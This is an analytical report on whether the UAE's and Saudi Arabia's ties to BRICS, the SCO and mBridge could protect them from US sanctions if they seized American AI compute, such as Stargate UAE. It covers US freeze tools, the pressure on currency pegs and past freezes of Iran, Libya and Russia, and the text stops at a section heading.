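# Gulf ties to BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and mBridge as protection against US sanctions

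## The American compute in the Gulf and the question of protection from sanctions

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, and these will run mostly on American chips. Both countries also have ties to the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), and China and Russia are prominent in both groups. The two Gulf states take part with China, but not Russia, in mBridge, a platform for cross-border payments in digital currency. If a Gulf government took over the American computing on its soil, Washington could freeze its assets and cut its banks off from the dollar. Would its ties to BRICS, the SCO and mBridge let it withstand those sanctions?

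"American compute" means US-designed AI chips that US companies use or operate in data centres, whoever owns the hardware. A "Gulf host" is a Gulf Arab state with American compute on its territory, chiefly the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A "takeover" is any step, by decree or by force, that gives the host government control of that compute against the wishes of its American users or of Washington. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has announced a plan for one. The possibility still matters because export controls work best before a chip leaves the United States. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, much of Washington's leverage comes from what it could do to the host.

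### Stargate UAE

The largest single project is a campus planned for Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. and Emirati governments unveiled the plans during President Trump's visit in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named the Emirati AI company G42 as leader of the consortium. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gives 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts (MW).

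G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's data centre directory entry, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the UAE took over the site, it would therefore probably be taking the use of machines that a company close to its rulers already owns, rather than seizing American property in the ordinary sense.

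Epoch AI projects that in December 2026 the site will have computing capacity equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. It will draw 200 MW and have a capital cost of $7.6 billion. Around January 2028, Epoch projects the equivalent of 2.02 million H100s, drawing 1 GW, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Computing capacity would grow eightfold while power use grows fivefold, which implies that the later buildings will use newer, more efficient chips. Reuters puts the cost of the same gigawatt at $30 billion, so the cost is uncertain by at least several billion dollars.

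The projections rely on old satellite images. Epoch AI's latest, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of work on others. The January 2028 date is a median estimate that assumes eight more buildings of 100 MW each will be built on a staggered schedule.

Slightly less has been built at the site than was projected for December 2026. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the running capacity as zero. Two weeks later Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished both buildings, which *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) also reports. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before regular use. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the campus's remaining 4 GW over several sites and perhaps to put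 some of it underground, while G42 maintains that work is going to plan.

Chips reach the site only with American permission. In November 2025 the US government approved the export of thousands of advanced chips for the campus, and around May 2026 the Emirati embassy in Washington announced that the first batch had arrived, with more on the way. Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* quotes the announcement and notes that it did not specify the type of chip. The May 2025 agreement allows the UAE to import far more, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with deliveries timed to match Emirati investment in American technology projects, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*.

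Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as one of its concessions for access to American compute. If the UAE counted on China's help against Washington, it would be relying on a partner it had recently agreed to exclude from its AI sector.

In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

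### Why the dollar gives Washington a hold

Sanctions are legal restrictions a government places on dealings with a country, company or person. "Financial retaliation" means American measures that freeze a state's assets or shut its banks and companies out of dollar payments. US law gives the president broad powers to impose these measures.

The US hold over foreign banks comes from the way dollars move between banks. Suppose a trader in Dubai buys soybeans from Brazil at a price in dollars. The trader's bank has a correspondent account at a bank in New York, which is an account one bank holds at another to pay in that bank's currency. The Dubai bank takes the money from the trader and instructs the New York bank to pay. If the seller's bank also has an account there, the New York bank lowers the Dubai bank's balance and raises that of the seller's bank. Otherwise, it passes the payment to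 another American bank. The payment exists only as entries in the books of American banks, even if the buyer and seller have never been to the United States. If the New York bank closes the account, the Dubai bank must find another way to pay or the sale falls through.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also depend on dollars to support their currencies. Both peg their currencies to the dollar, which means their central banks commit to exchanging them for dollars at a fixed rate. The rate is 3.6725 dirhams to the dollar in the UAE and 3.75 riyals in Saudi Arabia. When households and companies want to exchange dirhams for dollars, the Emirati central bank has to sell them dollars at that rate, and it can do so only while it has dollars it can deliver.

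Those dollars come from official reserves, the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank holds. *Trump weighs UAE currency swap as Abu Dhabi hints at yuan option* (The New Arab, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about $270 billion for the UAE's foreign-exchange reserves. The UAE has trillions of dollars more in sovereign wealth funds, which are state investment companies, separate from the reserves, that buy shares, bonds, property and whole businesses, often abroad. A government can order its funds to sell assets in an emergency, but a stake in a port or an office tower takes time to sell, and a freezing order could cover whatever the funds hold in the United States.

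The hardware is cheap compared with these sums. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost less than 3 per cent of the Emirati reserves, and the full gigawatt about 14 per cent. On price alone, it would be absurd to put the reserves at risk by taking over the hardware, but a host that fell out with Washington would get no further export licences and might value the chips it held at many times their cost.

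A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that is a direct claim on a central bank, as a banknote is. Wholesale CBDCs are only for payments between banks. If two central banks issue them on the same system, a bank in one country can pay a bank in the other without a correspondent account in New York, which is one possible way around the dollar.

### The three ties

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted other emerging economies. The UAE and Iran joined in 2024, while Saudi Arabia has not answered its invitation.

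The SCO is a security and economic organisation that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are dialogue partners, a status below full membership that carries no vote.

mBridge is a shared ledger on which participating central banks issue digital currencies and commercial banks exchange them across borders. The central banks of China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all take part, so an Emirati bank could in principle pay a Chinese one with no American bank in between.

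BRICS and the SCO are forums of governments, so any protection they gave would depend on what those governments chose to do. mBridge is a system for moving money, and it could be useful to a host even if no foreign government wanted to side with it openly, as long as the other central banks kept the host connected.

### The war with Iran

A war has been going on around these data centres since February 2026, straining the UAE's finances and setting two BRICS members against each other.

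- 28 February: The United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at US bases in the region and at the Gulf states that host them.
- March: Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the Strait of Hormuz to be under their full control, as the Chinese state agency records in Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). About a fifth of the world's oil and gas shipments pass through the strait. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
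- April: Iran's armed forces issued a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target. On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce, which Washington then extended.
- May: Iran attacked the UAE again, though on a smaller scale. By 10 May Emirati air defences had intercepted 551 ballistic missiles and 2,265 drones.
- June: Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding, but the negotiations that followed stalled.
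- July: US forces struck Iran after attacks on tankers in the strait, and Iran hit back at American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026).
- August: The UAE suspended all trade and financial dealings with Iran after reporting a missile attack on its ships, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Halts All Trade, Financial Dealings with Iran after Attack* (2026) recounts. At the end of the month it shot down an Iranian drone over its territorial waters, according to PBS News' *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* (2026).

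In early December 2026 the war continues, though less intensely than before. The two sides still exchange strikes, the US Navy is blockading Iranian ports and Iran claims control of the strait, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 7 December a projectile reportedly struck another tanker there, and Iran's nuclear chief said that the new supreme leader had not permitted nuclear talks. Saudi Arabia is also fighting the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The Houthis hit a skyscraper in Riyadh and say that Saudi air strikes then killed nine people, according to *Middle East conflict* (Pavithran, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

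In April, the governor of the UAE's central bank raised the idea of a swap line with officials of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve. A swap line lets one central bank obtain another's currency in exchange for its own, up to a limit. Trump said he was "surprised" that so rich a country might need the help. The UAE had not run out of dollars, and the request looks like a precaution. Still, the UAE was uneasy about its supply of dollars even though it had $270 billion in reserves, the United States was on its side and all its correspondent accounts were open. Emirati officials also hinted that they might sell oil for Chinese yuan if dollars ran short, which suggests that they saw the tie to China as leverage in Washington.

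A political break with the United States looks remote. Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a former adviser to the Emirati president, argued in April that American bases had become a burden and that it was time to consider closing them. But he also said the relationship was "here to stay", and he wanted the United States to keep supplying its best weapons. Any host country that seized American compute while missiles were still a threat would risk losing those weapons as well as its dollars.

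### Three ways a tie could protect, and what "withstand" means

A tie could protect a host by deterring American retaliation. This would work only if Washington expected, before imposing sanctions, that they would bring losses heavy enough to make it hold back, such as Chinese countermeasures against American companies or a Gulf decision to stop selling oil for dollars. A written promise of support would make that threat more credible, as would a record of partners accepting serious losses for one another. A summit declaration against sanctions in general would add little credibility.

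If deterrence failed, a tie could still replace what the United States had cut off. That would depend less on governments' promises than on payment systems and the volume of trade they handle. The host would need a route for payments, a currency to send along it, and suppliers willing to accept that currency for food, medicine and machine parts. Setting up the route is easier than finding a currency those suppliers will accept. A payment system that connects a Dubai bank to Shanghai doesn't help an importer whose supplier in São Paulo wants dollars.

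The remaining option is for partners to compensate the host by lending to it, opening a swap line in their own currency, or buying more of its oil. Replacing the Emirati reserves after a complete freeze would take up to $270 billion, not counting lost trade or the assets of the wealth funds. The value of compensation also depends on what the host can buy with it. The host could spend a large yuan loan on Chinese goods at once, but could use it to support a dollar peg only if somebody would exchange the yuan for dollars.

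Here, a host "withstands" retaliation for a takeover if it keeps its imports, banks and currency working for as long as the compute is worth holding. A host could meet this deliberately modest standard even if it lost growth, foreign investors and much of its wealth, as long as ships still unloaded, depositors could withdraw their money and people kept accepting dirhams or riyals. It could even abandon its dollar peg, if the currency settled at a lower rate and remained usable.

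The time limit matters as much as the standard, because AI hardware ages fast. Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE imply a cost of about $30,000 per H100-equivalent in the first two buildings and about $17,000 for the capacity that follows by January 2028. A host that kept the first chips would therefore own computing power that others could install about a year later for little more than half the price, and it would have no licence to buy newer chips. Its banks might need to withstand sanctions for some months if it wanted a single large training run, but they would need to do so for years if it meant to build an AI industry on the captured machines.

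## How US financial retaliation would reach a Gulf state

A US president could punish a takeover without waiting for Congress. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president control over foreign property and payments during a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the resulting programmes. Its measures range from freezing one company's assets, which a host state could tolerate for years, to freezing the state's reserves, which could start a run on its currency within days.

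### The tools in order of severity

The statute, reproduced in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, requires the president to first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The threat can be to national security, foreign policy or the economy, so a takeover of American compute would fit easily. Each new threat needs its own declaration, which does not itself freeze any assets. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately and then every six months, but does not need a vote.

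The narrowest use of these powers against a host would be to block named companies and funds. Once OFAC puts them on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, any American who holds their property must freeze it, and nobody in the United States may deal with them. The owner keeps title to the property but can't use it. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked owners hold half of it or more, so listing G42 would probably also block its data-centre company, Khazna. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The statute also protects a bank that obeys in good faith from being sued by its customer, so a New York bank has strong reasons to comply.

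Measures against a bank's correspondent account have a wider effect because they apply to all of the bank's customers. The Treasury can order American banks to close a foreign bank's account or to handle only certain payments through it. It did this in 2012 to China's Bank of Kunlun, which had worked with Iranian banks.

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury target the same accounts without a declared emergency. The Treasury must first find that a foreign bank, or a whole country, is of "primary money laundering concern", and can then choose among five measures. Four require American banks to collect or report information, and the fifth bars them from keeping correspondent accounts for the target. In February 2018 the Treasury only proposed the fifth measure against ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, but depositors rushed to withdraw. Within two weeks the European Central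 Bank had declared the bank failing or likely to fail. A takeover is not money laundering, so Washington would need other evidence against Emirati banks, which it could look for in Dubai's long history of handling Iranian money. Until February 2024 the UAE was on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering.

Secondary sanctions extend the pressure to countries that have no dispute with the Gulf state. A bank in Singapore or Mumbai that keeps working with a blocked Emirati bank could lose its own account in New York or be added to OFAC's sanctions list. Most banks would give up the Emirati business because they need dollars to serve nearly all their other customers.

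The harshest measure is an order against the central bank. Central banks keep cash and securities at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and at commercial custodians, which are banks that hold securities for others. An order would forbid these institutions to carry out the Gulf state's instructions. The securities would stay in the state's name, but its central bank couldn't sell them, lend them or borrow against them.

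IEEPA alone would not ordinarily let Washington confiscate the reserves it froze. The law allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from those who planned, aided or took part in the fighting against it. The war with Iran would not by itself justify confiscating Emirati property. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 so that the president could confiscate Russian state assets. A host state whose reserves were frozen could still hope to recover them, and Washington could use their return to bargain for the compute.

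### One payment from Dubai to Bangkok

Suppose a food importer in Dubai owes a Thai exporter $1 million for rice. The payment takes six steps, and the step at which the US stops it depends on the tool it uses.

1. The importer gives its Dubai bank about 3.67 million dirhams, and the bank commits $1 million of its own. *A reserve freeze works here, but with a delay.* The bank can pay from its own dollars today. When it goes to the central bank for more, the central bank may have none to deliver.
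2. The Dubai bank sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York, usually through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. The message moves no money, and SWIFT answers to Belgian and European law, so a US order doesn't stop this step directly.
3. The New York bank checks the names in the message against OFAC's list. *Blocking stops the payment here.* If the importer or the Dubai bank is on the list, the New York bank must put the money in a frozen account and report it. The exporter goes unpaid and the importer gets no refund.
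4. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the Dubai bank's account. *Correspondent-account limits and the fifth measure of Section 311 stop the payment here*, since there is no longer an account to deduct from.
5. The New York bank credits the Thai bank's account. If that account is at another American bank, the money moves over Fedwire or CHIPS, the two main US systems for large payments, and the second bank checks the names again.
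6. The Thai bank pays the exporter. *Secondary sanctions work here.* Even if the money could reach Bangkok, the Thai bank might refuse it to protect its own access to New York.

The Dubai bank could ask a bank in a third country to pay from that bank's New York account and leave the importer's name out of the payment message. IEEPA covers anyone who causes a violation, so Washington could punish both foreign banks for the payment the New York bank unknowingly processed. Paying in yuan or dirhams would avoid New York, but the Thai bank would still have to weigh the risk of secondary sanctions, and the exporter would have to be willing to accept the currency.

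### What Washington could freeze

The UAE had gross reserves of 947 billion dirhams ($258 billion) at the end of July 2026 (Central Bank of the UAE, *Monthly Statistical Bulletin*, 2026). The central bank's foreign assets, a slightly narrower measure, were 956.2 billion dirhams ($260 billion) at the end of September (Emarat Al Youm, *ارتفاع الأصول المصرفية 4% إلى 5.815 تريليون درهم خلال الربع الثالث*, 2026). Saudi reserves are larger but have fallen quickly, from $495 billion at the end of June (Arab News, *Saudi reserve assets rise 8% to $495bn as foreign holdings increase*, 2026) to 1,677.8 billion riyals ($447 billion) in October, after a fall of 4 per cent in one month (Argaam, *الأصول الاحتياطية في الخارج تنخفض ﺑ4% إلى 1677.8 مليار ريال*).

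The two states' holdings in the United States are easier to see from the American side:

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Official reserves, latest figure | $260bn | $447bn |
| US Treasury securities, September 2026 | $108.1bn | $135.9bn |
| All US securities, June 2025 | $333bn | $361bn |
| of which shares | $231bn | $215bn |

The September figures come from Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026), and those for all securities from a US Treasury survey. Both sets count every holder in each country, including wealth funds, banks and private investors, so they don't show what the reserves consist of. Semafor noted, for example, that in March 2026 Saudi reserves rose to a six-year high of $497 billion while the country's Treasury holdings fell. The Saudi central bank discloses only $9.93 billion in US securities, according to Okaz's *زادت 30.3%..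 استثمارات«ساما» بالأوراق الأمريكية 37.24 مليار ريال* (2026). Either other Saudi holders own most of the country's Treasuries or the disclosure leaves out most of the central bank's bonds.

The American figures probably understate the exposure. They come mainly from custodians in the United States, and the US Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* warns that bonds held through accounts overseas may appear under the wrong country. A Treasury bond that Abu Dhabi keeps with a custodian in Belgium can therefore count as Belgian. The survey also leaves out property, bank deposits and stakes in private companies.

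Gulf wealth funds publish little about where their money is. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the UAE's largest fund, has given a target range of 45 to 60 per cent for North America in recent annual reviews, without separating the United States from Canada. It doesn't publish its total assets, but if outside estimates of about $1 trillion are right, its target range amounts to $450–600 billion, more than the US securities that the Treasury attributes to the whole of the UAE.

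A host that planned a takeover could bring its money home first. The UAE is better placed to do this than Saudi Arabia because it holds more short-term debt, which turns into cash as it matures. In March, the UAE held $114.1 billion in Treasuries, of which $65.5 billion was short-term, compared with $42.6 billion of Saudi Arabia's $149.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE cut US Treasury holdings in March*. But a large withdrawal would warn Washington, and the money would need a safe place to go. Russia cut its Treasury holdings from $96 billion to $15 billion between March and May 2018. Four years later it still lost access to about half its reserves because Europe and Japan joined the freeze.

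### How a freeze reaches the dollar peg

To keep the dirham at its fixed rate, the central bank sells dollars to commercial banks for dirhams, moving the dollars from its accounts abroad to theirs. After a freeze, it couldn't transfer dollars from any blocked account. It would have to use dollars outside Washington's reach or sell euros, yuan or gold to a buyer willing to pay in dollars. If it ran short of dollars, it would have to ration them. Importers who missed out would offer more dirhams per dollar to anyone willing to sell, creating a second, weaker exchange rate alongside the official one.

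Only a small part of the Emirati reserves is cash. In July 2026 the central bank had $42 billion in current accounts and deposits with banks abroad, down from $91 billion a year earlier. It also had $202 billion in foreign securities and about $10 billion in gold. Normally it could sell the securities, or exchange its Treasury bonds for dollars through a New York Fed programme described in a *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima. A freeze would close that programme to the UAE when it was most needed.

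Emirati officials and commentators often cite the reserves' coverage of the monetary base, which consists of banknotes, banks' deposits at the central bank and the bills that banks buy from it. 24.ae's *الإمارات.. 120% نسبة تغطية القاعدة النقدية بالاحتياطيات الأجنبية في 2026* (2026) calls the coverage, close to 120 per cent, a record. In the September figures, foreign assets were 956.2 billion dirhams and the base was 801.9 billion. If Washington froze just 17 per cent of the foreign assets, the rest would no longer cover the base. Freezing 80 per cent would leave less than a quarter of the base covered.

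A simple formula shows how long the central bank could keep selling dollars:

weeks of cover = R(1 − b) / f

R is the reserves, b is the share that a freeze blocks, and f is the net outflow of dollars per week. The UAE had $270 billion in reserves in April 2026. At an outflow of $5 billion a week, these would last 54 weeks if nothing were blocked. If 80 per cent were blocked, the remaining $54 billion would last about 11 weeks. The table varies b and f, using illustrative values, not forecasts.

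| Weekly outflow (f) | Nothing blocked (b = 0) | 40% blocked (b = 0.4) | 80% blocked (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 135 weeks | 81 weeks | 27 weeks |
| $5bn | 54 weeks | 32 weeks | 11 weeks |
| $10bn | 27 weeks | 16 weeks | 5 weeks |

An outflow of $5 billion a week is realistic, because reserves have already fallen at close to that rate. In March 2026, the first full month of the war with Iran, gross reserves fell from $302 billion to $277 billion, nearly $6 billion a week. The central bank stopped counting shares in its reserves that month, but this explains only about $0.2 billion of the fall. Lower market prices may explain more of it. From the end of February to the end of July, the decline averaged $2 billion a week.

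Most of the dollars that left the central bank's reserves in March seem to have stayed in the UAE's banking system. The reserves fell by $26 billion, while commercial banks' foreign assets rose by $24 billion. This was reassuring in wartime because the banks had more foreign money to meet withdrawals. It would help much less against US sanctions, because Washington can freeze the dollars an Emirati bank keeps in New York as easily as the central bank's.

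A frightened public could take out far more than $5 billion a week. In July, residents other than the government had about $550 billion in dirham deposits. If they converted 5 per cent of that into dollars in a week, the central bank would have to supply $28 billion. Banks also owe their customers foreign currency. Foreign-currency deposits reached 737 billion dirhams ($201 billion) at the end of September, according to 24.ae's *بنوك الإمارات.. الودائع بالعملة الأجنبية تقفز إلى 737 مليار درهم* (2026). The central bank can create dirhams to rescue a bank, and it had about $8 billion in loans outstanding at the end of March after having none in February. But it can't create dollars, and depositors may seek to exchange the dirhams it lends to a struggling bank for dollars.

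The formula leaves out several things that could help a host. The host could let the dirham fall, its central bank could limit how many dollars each customer may buy, its wealth funds could sell assets outside the United States, and oil customers might keep paying in a currency it could use. But the formula also treats every unblocked dollar as usable, although secondary sanctions could deter the banks needed to move it. Even so, 11 weeks would be barely enough for one large training run on the captured chips, and Saudi Arabia, with its larger reserves, would have only about 18 weeks under the same assumptions.

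### Iran, Libya and Russia

The United States has frozen the reserves of several governments, and the share it could reach has varied widely.

On 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. President Carter froze the money that morning, in the first use of IEEPA. The order covered about $12 billion, including more than $5 billion in dollar deposits at American banks' branches abroad. A Gulf bank that moved its dollars from New York to the London branch of an American bank would therefore gain little protection. When Iran released the hostages in January 1981, the United States transferred about $8 billion under the settlement. About $5 billion of that went to repay or secure loans from banks, and Iran received a little under $3 billion immediately.

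Libya in 2011 resembled a Gulf state in having oil income, a small population and a large wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority. On 25 February, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces were killing protesters, President Obama blocked the property of the government, its central bank and the wealth fund, so the government couldn't use the fund as a separate reserve. Within days the Treasury had frozen more than $30 billion, and the total later reached about $37 billion. The United Nations Security Council ordered its own freeze on 26 February, so Libya couldn't escape by moving money to another financial centre. The United States released most of the money in December 2011, after the government had fallen.

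The largest freeze followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's roughly $630 billion in reserves. Only about $5 billion of the frozen money was in the United States. Most was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks. In the formula, b was a little under a half, but it would have been less than 0.01 if Washington had acted alone. Russia kept trading after the freeze, but it had no currency peg to defend.

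The UAE would be more exposed to Washington acting alone, because a central bank that has to deliver dollars has good reason to keep most of its reserves in them. The UAE's central bank publishes no breakdown by currency. If it owned every Treasury security that the American figures attribute to the UAE, they would make up about 42 per cent of its foreign assets, before counting its dollar deposits and other dollar bonds. Washington can freeze a large share of a country's reserves when they are kept in New York. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, it froze about $7 billion there, roughly three-quarters of the country's reserves.

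None of these governments was a partner that hosted American troops and had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in American companies. Iran was holding American diplomats, Gaddafi was killing his own citizens, Russia had invaded a neighbour and the Taliban had just defeated a government that the United States supported.

### Would Washington do this to a partner?

Turkey is a better test than Iran or Libya, because it belongs to NATO and hosts American forces. In August 2018 the Trump administration blocked the property of Turkey's justice and interior ministers over the detention of Andrew Brunson, an American pastor. The ministers had little to lose in the United States, but on 10 August Trump also doubled tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium, to 50 and 20 per cent. The lira fell by about 15 per cent that day. It had been weakening for months because of high inflation and foreign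 debt, so the sanctions worsened an existing crisis. Turkey's central bank raised its main interest rate to 24 per cent in September. A court freed Brunson on 12 October, and three weeks later the administration lifted the sanctions on the ministers.

Investors were already selling lira, so the United States could put enough pressure on Turkey by threatening more sanctions. It never froze Turkey's reserves or barred its main banks from the dollar. Turkey was an SCO dialogue partner, as the UAE and Saudi Arabia are now, but its most visible outside help came from Qatar, which pledged $15 billion of investment.

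Despite the dispute, Washington kept using sanctions against its ally. In December 2020 it penalised Turkey's defence procurement agency for buying Russian air-defence missiles. On 4 September 2026, OFAC blocked Golden Global, an investment bank in Istanbul, and two of its subsidiaries. Shakil, Lawder and Shalal (2026) reported in *US sanctions Turkish bank, two subsidiaries to pressure Iran* that the Treasury alleged the bank existed to move Iranian oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the action was "code for you are out of business" and that another bank would probably follow the next week.

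Golden Global was an easy target, ranking 35th among Turkish banks with about $517 million in assets. OFAC issued a general licence so that the bank's customers could wind down their dealings with it. Banks operating in the UAE have assets of 5.8 trillion dirhams, or nearly $1.6 trillion, about 3,000 times Golden Global's. In 2019, US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a much larger Turkish state bank, with evading Iran sanctions, but the Treasury did not respond by blocking it.

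Washington has sanctioned partners before, but its targets have been ministers, a procurement agency and a small bank. If a Gulf state took over a compute site, Washington would most likely start on a similar scale, by blocking the company that had taken control of the site and warning one or two banks. The host would then have to decide whether to return the compute before Washington went further. Freezing the host's central bank assets would go far beyond anything the United States has done to a partner, though no partner has ever taken over American technology of this value.

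### What could hold Washington back

Lawsuits would probably not stop a freeze in time. In 1981, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Supreme Court upheld the orders that cancelled creditors' claims on frozen Iranian assets and sent those assets back to Iran. The court limited IEEPA in February 2026, when it held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but the act expressly authorises blocking foreign property. Each listed Emirati company could still challenge its own listing by arguing that OFAC had the facts wrong or had exceeded its authority. However, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company cannot see, and the property normally stays frozen during the case.

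The cost to American companies is a more serious constraint. If OFAC blocked G42, OpenAI and Oracle would need a licence even to negotiate with the company that controls the site where they had planned to run their models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns shares in OpenAI, and blocking it would freeze those shares and stop it from investing more. American exporters sold about $27 billion of goods to the UAE in 2024 and would lose customers who could no longer pay in dollars. OFAC can limit the damage with licences for food, aircraft parts or existing contracts, but each licence also weakens the sanctions' effect on the host.

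Threatening to sell their Treasury bonds would be a weak response by the two Gulf states. They held $244 billion in September, less than 3 per cent of the $9.24 trillion held by foreigners. Total foreign holdings fell by $75.5 billion that month, more than nine times the UAE's reduction. The Gulf states would also have to sell before the US froze their holdings.

Damage to trust in the dollar would build more slowly. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years after the freeze on Russian assets, about twice their earlier pace. But foreign official holdings of Treasuries barely fell, from $3.88 trillion in May 2025 to $3.85 trillion a year later, and total foreign holdings rose by 4 per cent because private investors bought more. China's holdings fell by 10 per cent over the same year.

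Freezing the UAE's reserves could do more harm than freezing Russia's did, because the UAE had tied its currency to the dollar and counted on American protection. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar would have to ask whether their own savings were safe. Washington would therefore have good reason to start with narrower measures, especially if those alone could set off a run on the UAE's banks.

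## What BRICS membership gives the United Arab Emirates

At a summit in Johannesburg on 24 August 2023, the leaders of the five original BRICS countries invited the UAE to join. Qatar News Agency's *The BRICS Group Announces New Members, Expanding Its Reach* lists Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and Saudi Arabia as the other countries invited. The UAE joined on 1 January 2024 with Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran. Argentina declined, Saudi Arabia has not answered, and Indonesia joined in 2025.

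Membership gives the UAE a seat at every meeting and the power to block a joint declaration, but no claim on the other members' money. The UAE has not joined the BRICS reserve fund, and even if it had, the fund could replace only a small part of Emirati reserves after a large freeze.

### Why the UAE joined

One explanation for the UAE's decision to join is protection against sanctions. The invitation came 18 months after the freeze on Russia's reserves, when BRICS governments were discussing how to trade in yuan and other local currencies. In *BRICS+ and the Arab Gulf* (2024), the economist Alexandre Kateb puts the wish to "hedge" first among the Gulf states' motives, but he describes it as a broad rebalancing between Washington and Asia and doesn't discuss a reserve freeze.

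The timing suggests that fear of US sanctions was not the UAE's main reason for joining BRICS. The UAE joined the New Development Bank, the BRICS countries' lending bank, in October 2021, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine. It has also kept its dollar peg and large holdings of US Treasury bonds. A government worried mainly about the US freezing its assets would probably have moved more of its money out of dollars before joining.

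The UAE may also have joined for access to Asian markets. The United States has become a net exporter of oil and gas, while Asia buys most of the Gulf's oil. Kateb expects BRICS to help the Gulf states and China understand each other on prices and supply chains, and to help the Gulf states coordinate their investments in India. But BRICS is not a trade bloc and does not lower tariffs. The UAE gained better access to India through a bilateral trade agreement that took effect in May 2022, well before it was invited to join BRICS.

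Emirati statements best fit a third explanation, that the UAE wanted standing among non-Western states. When the country joined the bank in 2021, Obaid Al Tayer, then minister of state for financial affairs, called this a step towards a larger global role for the Emirati economy. After the Johannesburg invitation, President Mohamed bin Zayed welcomed the UAE's inclusion in an "important group" and spoke of cooperation for the prosperity of all nations. Neither man mentioned sanctions, but a government that relies on American weapons would have good reason not to say it wanted protection from them.

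The UAE paid no fee to join BRICS and gave up no other partnership, so even a modest gain in standing could justify membership, at least until Trump began threatening members with extra tariffs.

### What the members owe one another

BRICS has no founding treaty, no headquarters and no permanent staff. Its leaders have met every year since 2009 under a rotating chair, and they issue a joint declaration. None of these declarations obliges a member to defend another, lend to it or keep trading with it if it is sanctioned.

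The closest BRICS members have come to promising one another protection from sanctions is the declaration from their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. It condemns unilateral sanctions, including secondary sanctions, that are contrary to international law, and says that members neither impose nor support such sanctions without the approval of the United Nations Security Council (BRICS, 2025). The declaration is not a contract and does not oblige Indian and Chinese banks to go on serving the UAE, though an Emirati official might take it to mean that they would. A bank in Mumbai that fears losing its account in New York can't rely on the declaration in an American court.

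The condition about international law can also be interpreted broadly. The UAE had no UN mandate when it cut off trade with Iran, a fellow member, in August 2026, but it could defend this as a lawful response to a missile attack. Washington would have a similar argument after a takeover, because international law lets a state take proportionate countermeasures against another state's wrongful act. Any BRICS government that wanted to stay out of the dispute could accept that argument and still claim to honour the Rio declaration.

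BRICS members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) explains. The UAE would therefore need every other member's consent for the group to condemn American sanctions by name. Iran would probably agree readily, having lived under such sanctions for decades. India and Brazil would have to consider their trade with the United States, and India also wants American chips for its data centres.

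### The New Development Bank

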